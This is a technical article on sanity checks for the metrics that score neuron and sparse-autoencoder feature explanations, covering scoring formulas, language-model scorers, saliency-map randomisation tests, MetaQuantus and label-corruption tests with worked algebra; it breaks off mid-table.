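# Sanity checks for neuron explanation metrics and their use as tests of adversarial robustness

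## How a neuron explanation is scored

A neuron explanation is a short description of the inputs that activate one part of a neural network, such as "images of dogs" or "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". Researchers write these explanations, or have language models write them, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to understand how a network works by studying its internal parts. Each explanation is a guess, so researchers score it with an evaluation metric, a formula that measures how well the explanation matches the network's real activity. A sanity check tests the metric itself. A researcher makes a known change, such as swapping in a wrong explanation, and checks whether the score moves as it should.

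There are too many neuron explanations for people to check each one against the data, so scoring has to be at least partly automatic. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presented explanations written by GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2. Over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. What people believe about these neurons therefore depends heavily on the score.

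### Units, inputs and outputs

A unit is any part of a network that outputs one number for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) includes single neurons, channels of an image network, directions in activation space (weighted sums of neurons) and sparse autoencoder features. It excludes larger components such as attention heads, which do not output a single number.

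Much recent work on language models explains the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than raw neurons. Most neurons are hard to describe because they fire in largely unrelated contexts. An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the activations of a layer of the language model. The neurons in the SAE's hidden layer are its features. This hidden layer is much wider than the model layer, but only a few features can be active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with fewer than 60 features active at a time, in some cases out of 131,000. Each feature tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron in the language model.

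An explanation can describe which inputs activate a unit (input-based) or how the unit affects the network's output (output-based). If a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, r(x) is the activations of the other units in its layer, and g is the rest of the network, then the output is g(a(x), r(x)). An input-based explanation is a readable approximation of the function x → a(x). An output-based explanation approximates z → g(z, r(x)), where z is a value that an experimenter sets in place of a(x).

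Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't always reveal what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Activates on periods" is true either way. In the model Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They also scored explanations of effects directly, using an intervention score. It measures how much more probability a second model assigns to the explanation when given text generated with the feature switched on than when given text generated normally. Across features, this score had a slight negative correlation with an input-based score, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to name. Gur-Arieh,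 Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a description should cover both inputs and effects. Most published explanations are still input-based, and the metrics that follow grade only how well an explanation describes inputs.

### Two vectors

Scoring starts with a probing dataset of n inputs. Running the network on each input and recording the unit's activation gives the activation vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A person or a model then judges whether each input contains the concept in the explanation. These judgments form the concept vector c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is the probability that input i contains the concept. A metric is a function s(a, c) that returns one number.

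Oikarinen and colleagues call this scheme NeuronEval and fit 19 earlier evaluation methods into it, including some that look very different from each other. An input can be a whole image or text, a single pixel, or a single token (a word or piece of a word). The inputs used for scoring should not overlap with those used to write the explanation, or overfitting can raise the score.

Many metrics need binary values. The usual way to binarise activations is to set the top fraction α to 1 and the rest to 0. With α = 0.05, a unit counts as active on the 5% of inputs where its activation is highest. Concept values are rounded at 0.5. α is a free parameter, and no single value suits all units, since some fire on a tenth of the data and others on one input in ten thousand.

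The source of the concept labels matters as much as the formula. Labels can come from an existing dataset, such as the images with a label on every pixel used in Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues. They can also come from human raters, in which case cᵢ is the share of raters who see the concept in input i. Raters are expensive, and most such studies show them only the inputs that activate the unit most. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of features in a medical search system, instead showed five medical experts 15 passages that activated a feature and 15 that did not. The experts used the explanation to judge, on a four-point scale, whether the feature would fire. Their averaged answers correlated with the true labels at 0.81 and were right on 27 of the 30 passages. The test was small, though, and the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability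 scores.

A model can also label the inputs, which makes it practical to label every one. Alternatively, a model can generate new inputs, each labelled with the prompt that produced it. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model read the explanation and write one set of prompts that should activate the feature and a second set, close in meaning, that should not. The score combines the share of the first set above an activation threshold with the share of the second set at or below it. Labels based on prompts can be wrong when the negative examples come from ordinary data. If "dog" means "generated from the prompt 'dog'", every real photograph of a dog in the comparison set counts as a non-dog.

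### The formulas

After binarisation, every input falls into one of four groups. An input is a true positive (TP) if the unit is active and the concept is present, a false positive (FP) if the unit is inactive but the concept is present, a false negative (FN) if the unit is active but the concept is absent, and a true negative (TN) if the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. In the table, these abbreviations stand for the number of inputs in each group.

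| Metric | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the inputs that activate the unit, the share with the concept |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the inputs with the concept, the share that activate the unit |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of recall and precision |
| IoU (intersection over union) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | Inputs with both, divided by inputs with at least one |
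| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | Share of inputs where unit and concept agree |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Accuracy on active inputs and on silent inputs, averaged |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²] | How closely a and c follow a straight line (ā and c̄ are the means) |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢcᵢ / √[Σaᵢ² · Σcᵢ²] | The same, without subtracting the means |
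| Mean activation difference (MAD) | mean of a where c = 1, minus mean of a where c = 0 | How much harder the unit fires when the concept is present |

F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises whenever IoU rises.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen input that activates the unit has a higher concept value than a randomly chosen input that does not, with ties counting half. When the concept labels are zeros and ones, AUC equals the balanced accuracy. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation lowers a threshold on the concept value step by step, counts every input above the threshold as "concept present", and finds the recall and precision at each step. AUPRC is the sum of these precisions, each weighted by the recall gained at that step.

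Other metrics in the literature include Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, and weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI). WPMI sums log(cᵢ) − λ·log(c̄) over the active inputs. The second term penalizes concepts that are common across all inputs, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Recall and precision swap depending on what is treated as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activations as the truth and the concept as a prediction of them. One can also treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, with the concept labels as the truth. True positives and true negatives then stay the same, but false positives become false negatives and vice versa, so recall becomes precision. For example, Zhou and colleagues, in a 2015 study with human raters, reported as "precision" what the table calls recall. Balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC also change under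 the swap, and the swapped versions are called inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC and inverse AUPRC.

### Six images and a pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with a probing dataset of six images, in this order: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. The unit fires only on pets, so its binarised activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). There are four candidate explanations. "Dog" has the concept vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), "cat" has (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), "pet" has the same vector as the unit, and "animal" is 1 on all six images.

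| Metric | "animal" | "pet" (correct) | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |
| Precision | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 1 of 1 (1.00) |
| IoU | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. The formula doesn't count the three animals that fail to activate it. Precision has the opposite flaw. It gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores because the unit activates on every dog and every cat, and it doesn't count the pets that each explanation leaves out. Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other explanation.

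Studies that ask human raters about only the most activating inputs measure recall, even if they call it something else, and recall cannot be used to distinguish "pet" from "animal". These studies limit the inputs to save money. Recall depends only on the concept labels of the active inputs, so raters don't need to label the rest.

Explanations of language model features can also be too broad or too narrow. A 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and has high precision but low recall.

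### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

For units of language models, a second language model usually does the scoring. There are three common ways to set it the task.

Simulation is the oldest of these scoring methods. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it in the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement. The scorer reads the explanation and a stretch of text, then predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. Chen (2026) specifies in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the correlation is computed over the pooled tokens of all the texts, with one overall mean. In NeuronEval's terms, the predictions are the concept vector. The scorer does not need to know the unit's scale, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the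 correlation.

Detection tests an explanation on whole passages instead of individual tokens. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage, then answers yes or no to whether the passage activates the feature. EleutherAI's version tests each feature on five activating passages from each tenth of its activation range, including weak activations, plus twenty random passages that do not activate it. The scorer sees activating and non-activating passages mixed together, five at a time.

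In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the neuron. EleutherAI takes seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, marks the active tokens in five of them and marks inactive tokens in the other two. The number of wrong marks equals the average number of marks across the examples.

Chen defines the score for both detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy, the average of the rate of "yes" on positive items and the rate of "no" on negative items. A scorer that always says yes gets 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC for the same two tasks, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

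The scores also differ, sometimes in useful ways. An explanation that names the right token but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Simulation is by far the most expensive method. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 passages each and Llama 70b as the scorer, would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 explanations against the text, and fuzzing scores agreed best with those ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

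### Top-and-random sampling

Expense also leads evaluators to take a common shortcut when choosing the texts. Paulo and colleagues report that an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. In a random sample of 50 contexts, the chance that even one activates the feature is less than one in 200, so a score computed on that sample would be uninformative.

Top-and-random sampling avoids this problem by drawing half of the sample from the most activating inputs and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues imitate it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 from the whole dataset. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the SAE, uses a variant that gives the judge model 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones. Sampling this way gets more information from a small number of texts, but it also biases the score towards recall, because half of the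 sample now consists of the unit's strongest activations.

### What a check can change, and what a metric owes

A score depends on an explanation, a set of labeled inputs, and a network. A sanity check can change any of these. It can replace the explanation with another unit's, or broaden or narrow it by adding or removing concept labels. It can alter the texts or images, or draw a new sample. It can also replace the network's trained weights with random ones.

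A good metric has to give a lower score when "pet" becomes "animal" in an explanation, or when the explanation is assigned to a different unit. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning should not affect the score, nor should drawing a fresh sample from the same data. Doubling all of a unit's activations should not affect it either, since the unit still fires on the same inputs in the same proportions. Doubling leaves Pearson correlation and cosine similarity unchanged but doubles the raw MAD. Adding a constant to every activation changes cosine similarity but not Pearson correlation or MAD.

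A metric can be stable without being informative. A formula that returned 0.7 for everything would be perfectly stable, but it couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Van der Ben and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features (1 is perfect, and they call anything under 0.5 poor). When they paraphrased the explanations, simulation scored 0.86 and 0.93 on their two models, and fuzzing scored 0.24 and 0.27. When they redrew the activating examples, simulation fell to roughly zero on both models. Fuzzing's low stability under paraphrasing is surprising because it agreed well with human raters in Paulo and colleagues' study. The two groups used different scorers and formulas, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

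The result of a check also depends on how the changes are chosen. Random changes are drawn without looking at the score, so a check that uses them measures the metric's typical behavior. An adversarial attack tries many changes and keeps the one that causes the largest scoring error, such as a wrong explanation that scores high or a harmless edit that lowers the score of a correct one. Suppose one in 10,000 wrong explanations gets a high score from a given metric. A check with 1,000 random draws will miss the problem about nine times in ten, while an attacker who can try 100,000 explanations will almost certainly find it.

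EleutherAI's "stop" feature is a small example of the gap. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it is correct on nearly every random negative because random text seldom contains the word. Exposing the error requires a negative example such as "the bus stop was empty", which someone has to look for deliberately.

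## Earlier sanity checks for saliency maps and their metrics

The best-known early sanity checks were for saliency maps, which explain a single prediction rather than a unit. A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it mattered to the network's answer, and people usually view the map as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel. Researchers proposed many refinements, often guided by how convincing the pictures looked.

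In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on judging the maps by eye. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output and continuing until all the weights are random. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, an image classifier. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. They also tried randomising each layer separately while keeping the learned weights in the others.

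The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. This network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned about images and labels, it should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

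| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | Weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients | Map changed (pass) |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative input) on the way back | Map hardly changed (fail) |
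| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided BackProp | Map hardly changed (fail) |
| Gradient⊙input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Split |
| Integrated Gradients | Sums gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Split |

Guided BackProp gave nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. That rules it out for debugging, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't reveal a fault in them. In the label test, if a method's map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the method wasn't explaining the link between scans and diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a plain edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

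The results were split because some maps used absolute values and others kept their plus and minus signs. With absolute values, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient⊙input stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomised. With signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the image, so the image's shapes appear in the map whatever the gradient is. For example, on a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found the same effect of the multiplication and that conclusions from images do not directly transfer to text.

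### Criticism of the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in 2018 that their method passes the sanity check if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues published results for both comparisons that agree on that point, so the remaining dispute is over which comparison is right.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a deeper problem. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network may respond to it as well, and the two maps will then match even if the method is sound. The choice of task confounds the result. They therefore proposed to average the difference between the maps over several tasks t:

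Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. The original test is the special case with only "natural" tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided BackProp now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the correct object.

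Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, which the original tests were meant to avoid, although they had built the tasks and knew the right answer. The plain gradient and Guided BackProp both pass the revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer either one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the network, but they suspect that this condition is too weak to separate existing methods.

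Another criticism of the randomisation test is that it can rank saliency methods differently from other tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the 30 image regions that scored highest in a map and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided BackProp did poorly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients under occlusion. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

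Part of the gap comes from noise. SSIM is a product of two fractions, and for two image patches A and B one of them is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is zero and only C₂ is left on top, so the similarity is close to zero. The randomisation test counts low similarity as success. A method that outputs noise and explains nothing would therefore get an excellent score, and gradients in deep networks are themselves rather noisy.

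The rest of the gap arises because randomisation sometimes changes little. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so an accurate map should leave it blank both before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing as much as the stronger one under random weights. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

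Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism of Guided BackProp. Guided BackProp's maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, so learned lower layers can't explain the resemblance, though Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task still could. The occlusion test is also imperfect, since blurred patches produce images unlike any the network was trained on.

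*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) responded instead by changing the methods. It compares the gradients for all the labels, not just the chosen one, and zeroes out pixels that fail this comparison. With that change, gradient⊙input and LRP pass. The change may well improve the maps, but it also shows that people can design methods to pass a published check. Binder and colleagues' result means that adding noise would be a much easier way to pass.

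### From checking maps to checking metrics

By then researchers also had many metrics for saliency maps, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested such metrics. According to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), several popular metrics of faithfulness (whether a map matches what drives the prediction) correlated only weakly with one another. A method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another, and some metrics depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented.

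*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a general framework for such checks. Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real network, so researchers can't directly test a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures what it should. They can test its reliability by changing the image or the network, confirming the effect on the prediction, and seeing how the score responds. MetaQuantus tests whether a metric is resilient to noise, meaning its scores barely change after a minor change to the image or network, and whether it has what Hedström and colleagues call "reactivity to adversary", meaning its scores move after a disruptive one.

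A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if the predicted class changes. The framework makes both kinds with random noise, and these are the example settings:

| What changes | Minor | Disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Image: add uniform noise to each pixel | Between −0.001 and 0.001 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Network: multiply each weight by Gaussian noise with mean 1 | Spread of 0.001 | Spread of 2 |

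Each failure mode gets two scores. Intra-consistency (IAC) compares a metric's scores before and after the change:

IAC = (1/K) · Σₖ d(q, q′ₖ)

Here q is the list of scores on N unchanged test images, q′ₖ is the list after the k-th of K random changes, and d is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is low when the scores have shifted systematically. For disruptive changes the framework uses 1 − IAC, so a higher value is always better.

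Inter-consistency (IEC) covers L explanation methods at once:

IEC = (1/(N·L)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ

For minor changes, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if method j keeps its rank on image i, and 0 otherwise. For disruptive changes, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if the method's score gets worse. The meta-consistency score (MC) is the plain average of the four results, and a perfect score is 1.

Using p-values makes the scale harder to interpret. P-values average about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance, so a metric with harmless random jitter would get about 0.5 for intra-consistency under minor changes. Its MC could not go much above 0.88 even if everything else were perfect.

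Hedström and colleagues tested the framework with two deliberately useless metrics. One returned the same scores regardless of the input. It got 1 on both noise scores and 0 on both reactivity scores, for an MC of 0.5. The other drew its scores at random, from a different distribution after each change. On the image test, its intra-consistency was 0.02 for minor changes and 0.98 for disruptive ones, and its MC works out at about 0.31.

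### How the saliency metrics did

The main experiment tested ten metrics on four image datasets. These are the results for ImageNet, with 206 images and three explanation methods, averaged over the image and network tests.

| Metric | What it measures | MC |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | How fast the prediction falls as the top-rated pixels are replaced | 0.698 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | How much the map changes when weights are random | 0.697 |
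| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is on a few pixels | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | How much the map changes per unit of change in the image | 0.615 |
| Max-Sensitivity | The largest change in the map under slight noise | 0.610 |
| Random Logit | How much the map differs between two classes | 0.604 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the map's total that falls on the object | 0.580 |
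| Complexity | How evenly the map is spread (entropy) | 0.562 |
| Pointing-Game | Whether the top pixel falls on the object | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether pixel ratings match the effect of masking random groups of pixels | 0.480 |

No metric came close to 1, and many of the differences between scores are small relative to the standard deviations, which range from 0.03 to almost 0.1. Faithfulness Correlation scored slightly below the constant metric's 0.5. Its main weakness was inconsistent ranking. Under minor noise, methods kept their rank 34% of the time in one test and 33% in the other, while random ranking of the three methods would give 33%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Faithfulness Correlation got 19%, while random ranking of the six methods would give 17%.

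Pointing-Game had the opposite problem. In one of the two tests on MNIST, it got exactly the same four scores as the constant metric. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the marked object regions in MNIST are the cause. These cover about 35% of the image and sometimes as much as 64%, so even a scrambled map has a good chance of pointing inside them. On a dataset where the region covered 25%, Pointing-Game reacted much more strongly to disruption in one of the tests.

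Across the four datasets, the robustness and randomisation metrics did best overall and the complexity metrics did worst. The localisation metrics, including Pointing-Game, also had similar profiles on three network architectures.

Model Parameter Randomisation turns Adebayo and colleagues' weight test into a metric, and it came second on ImageNet. Yet Binder and colleagues had already shown that this kind of test rewards noise. MetaQuantus cannot detect that flaw, because the metric can reward noise consistently. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability doesn't imply validity, citing Binder and colleagues.

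### What "adversary" means in MetaQuantus

For "reactivity to adversary", the disruptive change is random noise strong enough to change the predicted class. The procedure doesn't search for this noise or use the metric's score to choose it. The paper's abstract calls the same property "reactivity to randomness", which is the better name because there is no adversary.

Hedström and colleagues discuss real adversarial attacks in an appendix. They note that someone could attack the framework through its own definitions by searching for the strongest change that leaves the prediction the same, or the weakest one that flips it. They think this would serve no practical purpose, since the framework is meant to help people choose reliable methods. That is reasonable if everyone running the test wants an honest answer, but it doesn't address what happens when someone benefits from a high score. They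 also use the word "adversarial" for the two useless metrics, which they designed by hand to fail rather than finding them by search.

Attacks on saliency maps were already a separate line of research. Adebayo and colleagues cite two 2017 papers, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, that manipulated the maps in unintended ways. A high reactivity score in MetaQuantus shows only that a metric's scores change when noise disrupts the prediction, so it is not evidence that the metric would withstand such manipulation.

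### From one image to every input

A metric for neuron explanations also needs both stability and sensitivity. Van der Ben and colleagues' paraphrasing test checks noise resilience, while the missing and extra labels tests check sensitivity by damaging the concept labels and requiring the score to fall. Researchers have also adapted the random-weights test to neuron explanations, using randomised language models and random SAE features. Yona and Greenfeld's warning applies there too, because a random network can still respond to real structure in its inputs.

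The perturbations themselves don't transfer as easily. A saliency map explains the prediction for one image, so noise that changes that prediction changes what the map is supposed to explain. But a neuron explanation covers all inputs, and noise on one of 10,000 images alters only one entry in the activation vector and usually barely changes the score. A unit also has no predicted class, so MetaQuantus's distinction between minor and disruptive changes would need a new definition, perhaps based on how many inputs cross the unit's activation threshold.

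Neuron explanations have an advantage over saliency maps. The correct saliency map is unknown, but researchers can record a unit's activations on every input in the probing dataset, and people can check the concept labels. A researcher can therefore start with a concept known to fit a unit, corrupt its labels by a chosen amount, and work out in advance what each formula should do.

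## Removing and adding concept labels: the two tests and their algebra

Oikarinen and colleagues corrupt the concept labels in two ways. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a concept's positive labels. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until the concept has about twice as many. Both tests start from a concept that fits the unit, so either change makes the explanation worse and should lower the score.

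### From labels to a pass rate

Both tests use labels that are exactly 0 or 1. Suppose 100 images out of 100,000 show a dog. In the missing labels test, each of the 100 positive labels has a 50% chance of becoming 0, which leaves about 50. In the extra labels test, all 100 stay, and each of the other 99,900 labels becomes 1 with probability

‖c‖ / (n − ‖c‖) = 100 / 99,900 ≈ 0.001

where ‖c‖ is the number of positive labels and n is the number of inputs. On average this creates 100 new "dogs", which could be teapots or street scenes.

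The next step is to compare the scores. If aₖ is the activation vector of unit k, c is the original concept vector and c′ is the corrupted one, the score difference is

Δs(k) = E[s(aₖ, c′) − s(aₖ, c)]

where E is the average over random draws of c′. Oikarinen and colleagues first rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1. Pearson correlation normally runs from −1 to 1, so rescaling halves its falls.

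They then count how many units' scores went down:

Decrease Acc = (1/|K|) · Σₖ 1[Δs(k) < −ε]

K is the set of units, 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.001. Decrease Acc is the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, on both real and simulated units.

The size of the fall doesn't matter beyond that threshold. A metric that falls by 0.002 on every unit gets 100%, while one that falls by 0.3 on 85% of units and doesn't change on the rest fails. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted to know only whether a metric detects the damage to the labels on every unit.

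The definition averages over draws, but most of the reported results use a single draw per unit. With one draw, a score can drop by chance even if it has no systematic response. Precision doesn't change on average when labels are removed, yet its Decrease Acc was 47% on the output neurons of ViT-B-16, an image classifier. Averaging over 100 draws lowered this to 39%. A result near 50% can therefore be due to noise alone and shouldn't count as a partial pass. The extra draws didn't change which metrics passed.

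### The errors that the tests imitate

The missing labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. It also covers polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. If a unit fires on both cats and cars, the correct explanation is "cats or cars", and "cats" alone is too narrow because it leaves out the cars.

The extra labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "bird" for a unit that fires only on flying birds. Spurious patterns lead to the same error. If a unit's top images all contain grass, a person may write "grass" even though the unit does not fire on most pictures of grass.

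Oikarinen and colleagues think most real failures are closely related to one of these two errors. But some explanations contain both, such as "black animals" for a cat unit, which leaves out white cats and includes black dogs. The tests never remove and add labels at the same time, so they don't measure how a metric balances one error against the other.

Choosing labels at random is also a simplification. When the unit's activations are binary and match the concept exactly, the choice of which labels to remove doesn't affect the score, because the formulas use only the counts. Removing the labels from 50 random cats gives the same score as removing them from 50 white cats. The choice can matter a lot when activations are graded. For example, broadening "dog" to "canine" adds wolves, and a dog unit may well fire weakly on wolves, so the correlation would fall less than if the labels were added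 to teapots. Random additions are therefore probably easier to detect than the extra labels from a realistic, overly broad concept.

### Four frequencies

The effect on binary metrics follows from the four groups of inputs. Here TP, FN, FP and TN are shares of all inputs instead of counts, so they add up to 1. As before, FN is the share where the unit is active without the concept, and FP is the share where the concept is present but the unit is inactive.

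Let p be the probability of deleting a positive label, and let r be the number of new labels for each existing one. The standard tests use p = ½ and r = 1. In the extra labels test, each unlabelled input then becomes positive with probability

q = r · (TP + FP) / (FN + TN)

The unit's activations stay the same, so inputs only move between TP and FN or between FP and TN:

| Group | Missing labels | Extra labels |
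|---|---|---|
| TP | (1 − p)·TP | TP + q·FN |
| FN | FN + p·TP | (1 − q)·FN |
| FP | (1 − p)·FP | FP + q·TN |
| TN | TN + p·FP | (1 − q)·TN |

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), and its denominator is the share of active inputs, which neither test changes. Deleting labels multiplies recall by 1 − p. Adding labels changes it to (TP + q·FN) / (TP + FN), which is never lower than the original recall. Recall therefore fails the extra labels test on every unit, whatever the explanation.

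Precision after deletion is

(1 − p)·TP / [(1 − p)·TP + (1 − p)·FP] = TP / (TP + FP)

The factor 1 − p cancels, and precision stays where it was.

Failing the missing labels test can be an advantage when the labels are incomplete, as they are when they come from the prompts of generated images. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that most evaluations with such labels use metrics that fail the test, such as inverse AUC and MAD, and that this is desirable because gaps in the labels then do little harm. But the same metrics can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. The researchers suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023.

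### A unit that matches its concept perfectly

The algebra is simplest for an ideal unit that fires on every input with the concept and on no others. Its FN and FP are zero, its TP equals the activation frequency γ, and its TN is 1 − γ. All the metrics in the table start at 1, and the tests reduce them to the following values.

| Metric | After missing labels | After extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 − p | 1 |
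| Precision | 1 | 1 / (1 + r) |
| F1 | (2 − 2p) / (2 − p) | 2 / (2 + r) |
| IoU | 1 − p | 1 / (1 + r) |
| Accuracy | 1 − pγ | 1 − rγ |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − p/2 | 1 − rγ / [2(1 − γ)] |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | ½ + (1 − γ) / [2(1 − γ + pγ)] | (2 + r) / [2(1 + r)] |

For example, in the F1 entry for missing labels, TP is now (1 − p)γ, FN is pγ and FP is still zero. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it equals 2(1 − p)γ / [2(1 − p)γ + pγ]. The γ cancels and leaves (2 − 2p) / (2 − p), which is two thirds when p is ½.

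With the standard p and r, the score differences are:

| Metric | Missing labels: Δs | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.001 | Extra labels: Δs | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −½ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| F1 | −⅓ | −0.333 | −0.333 | −⅓ | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| IoU | −½ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −½ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy | −γ/2 | −0.05 | −0.0005 | −γ | −0.1 | −0.001 |
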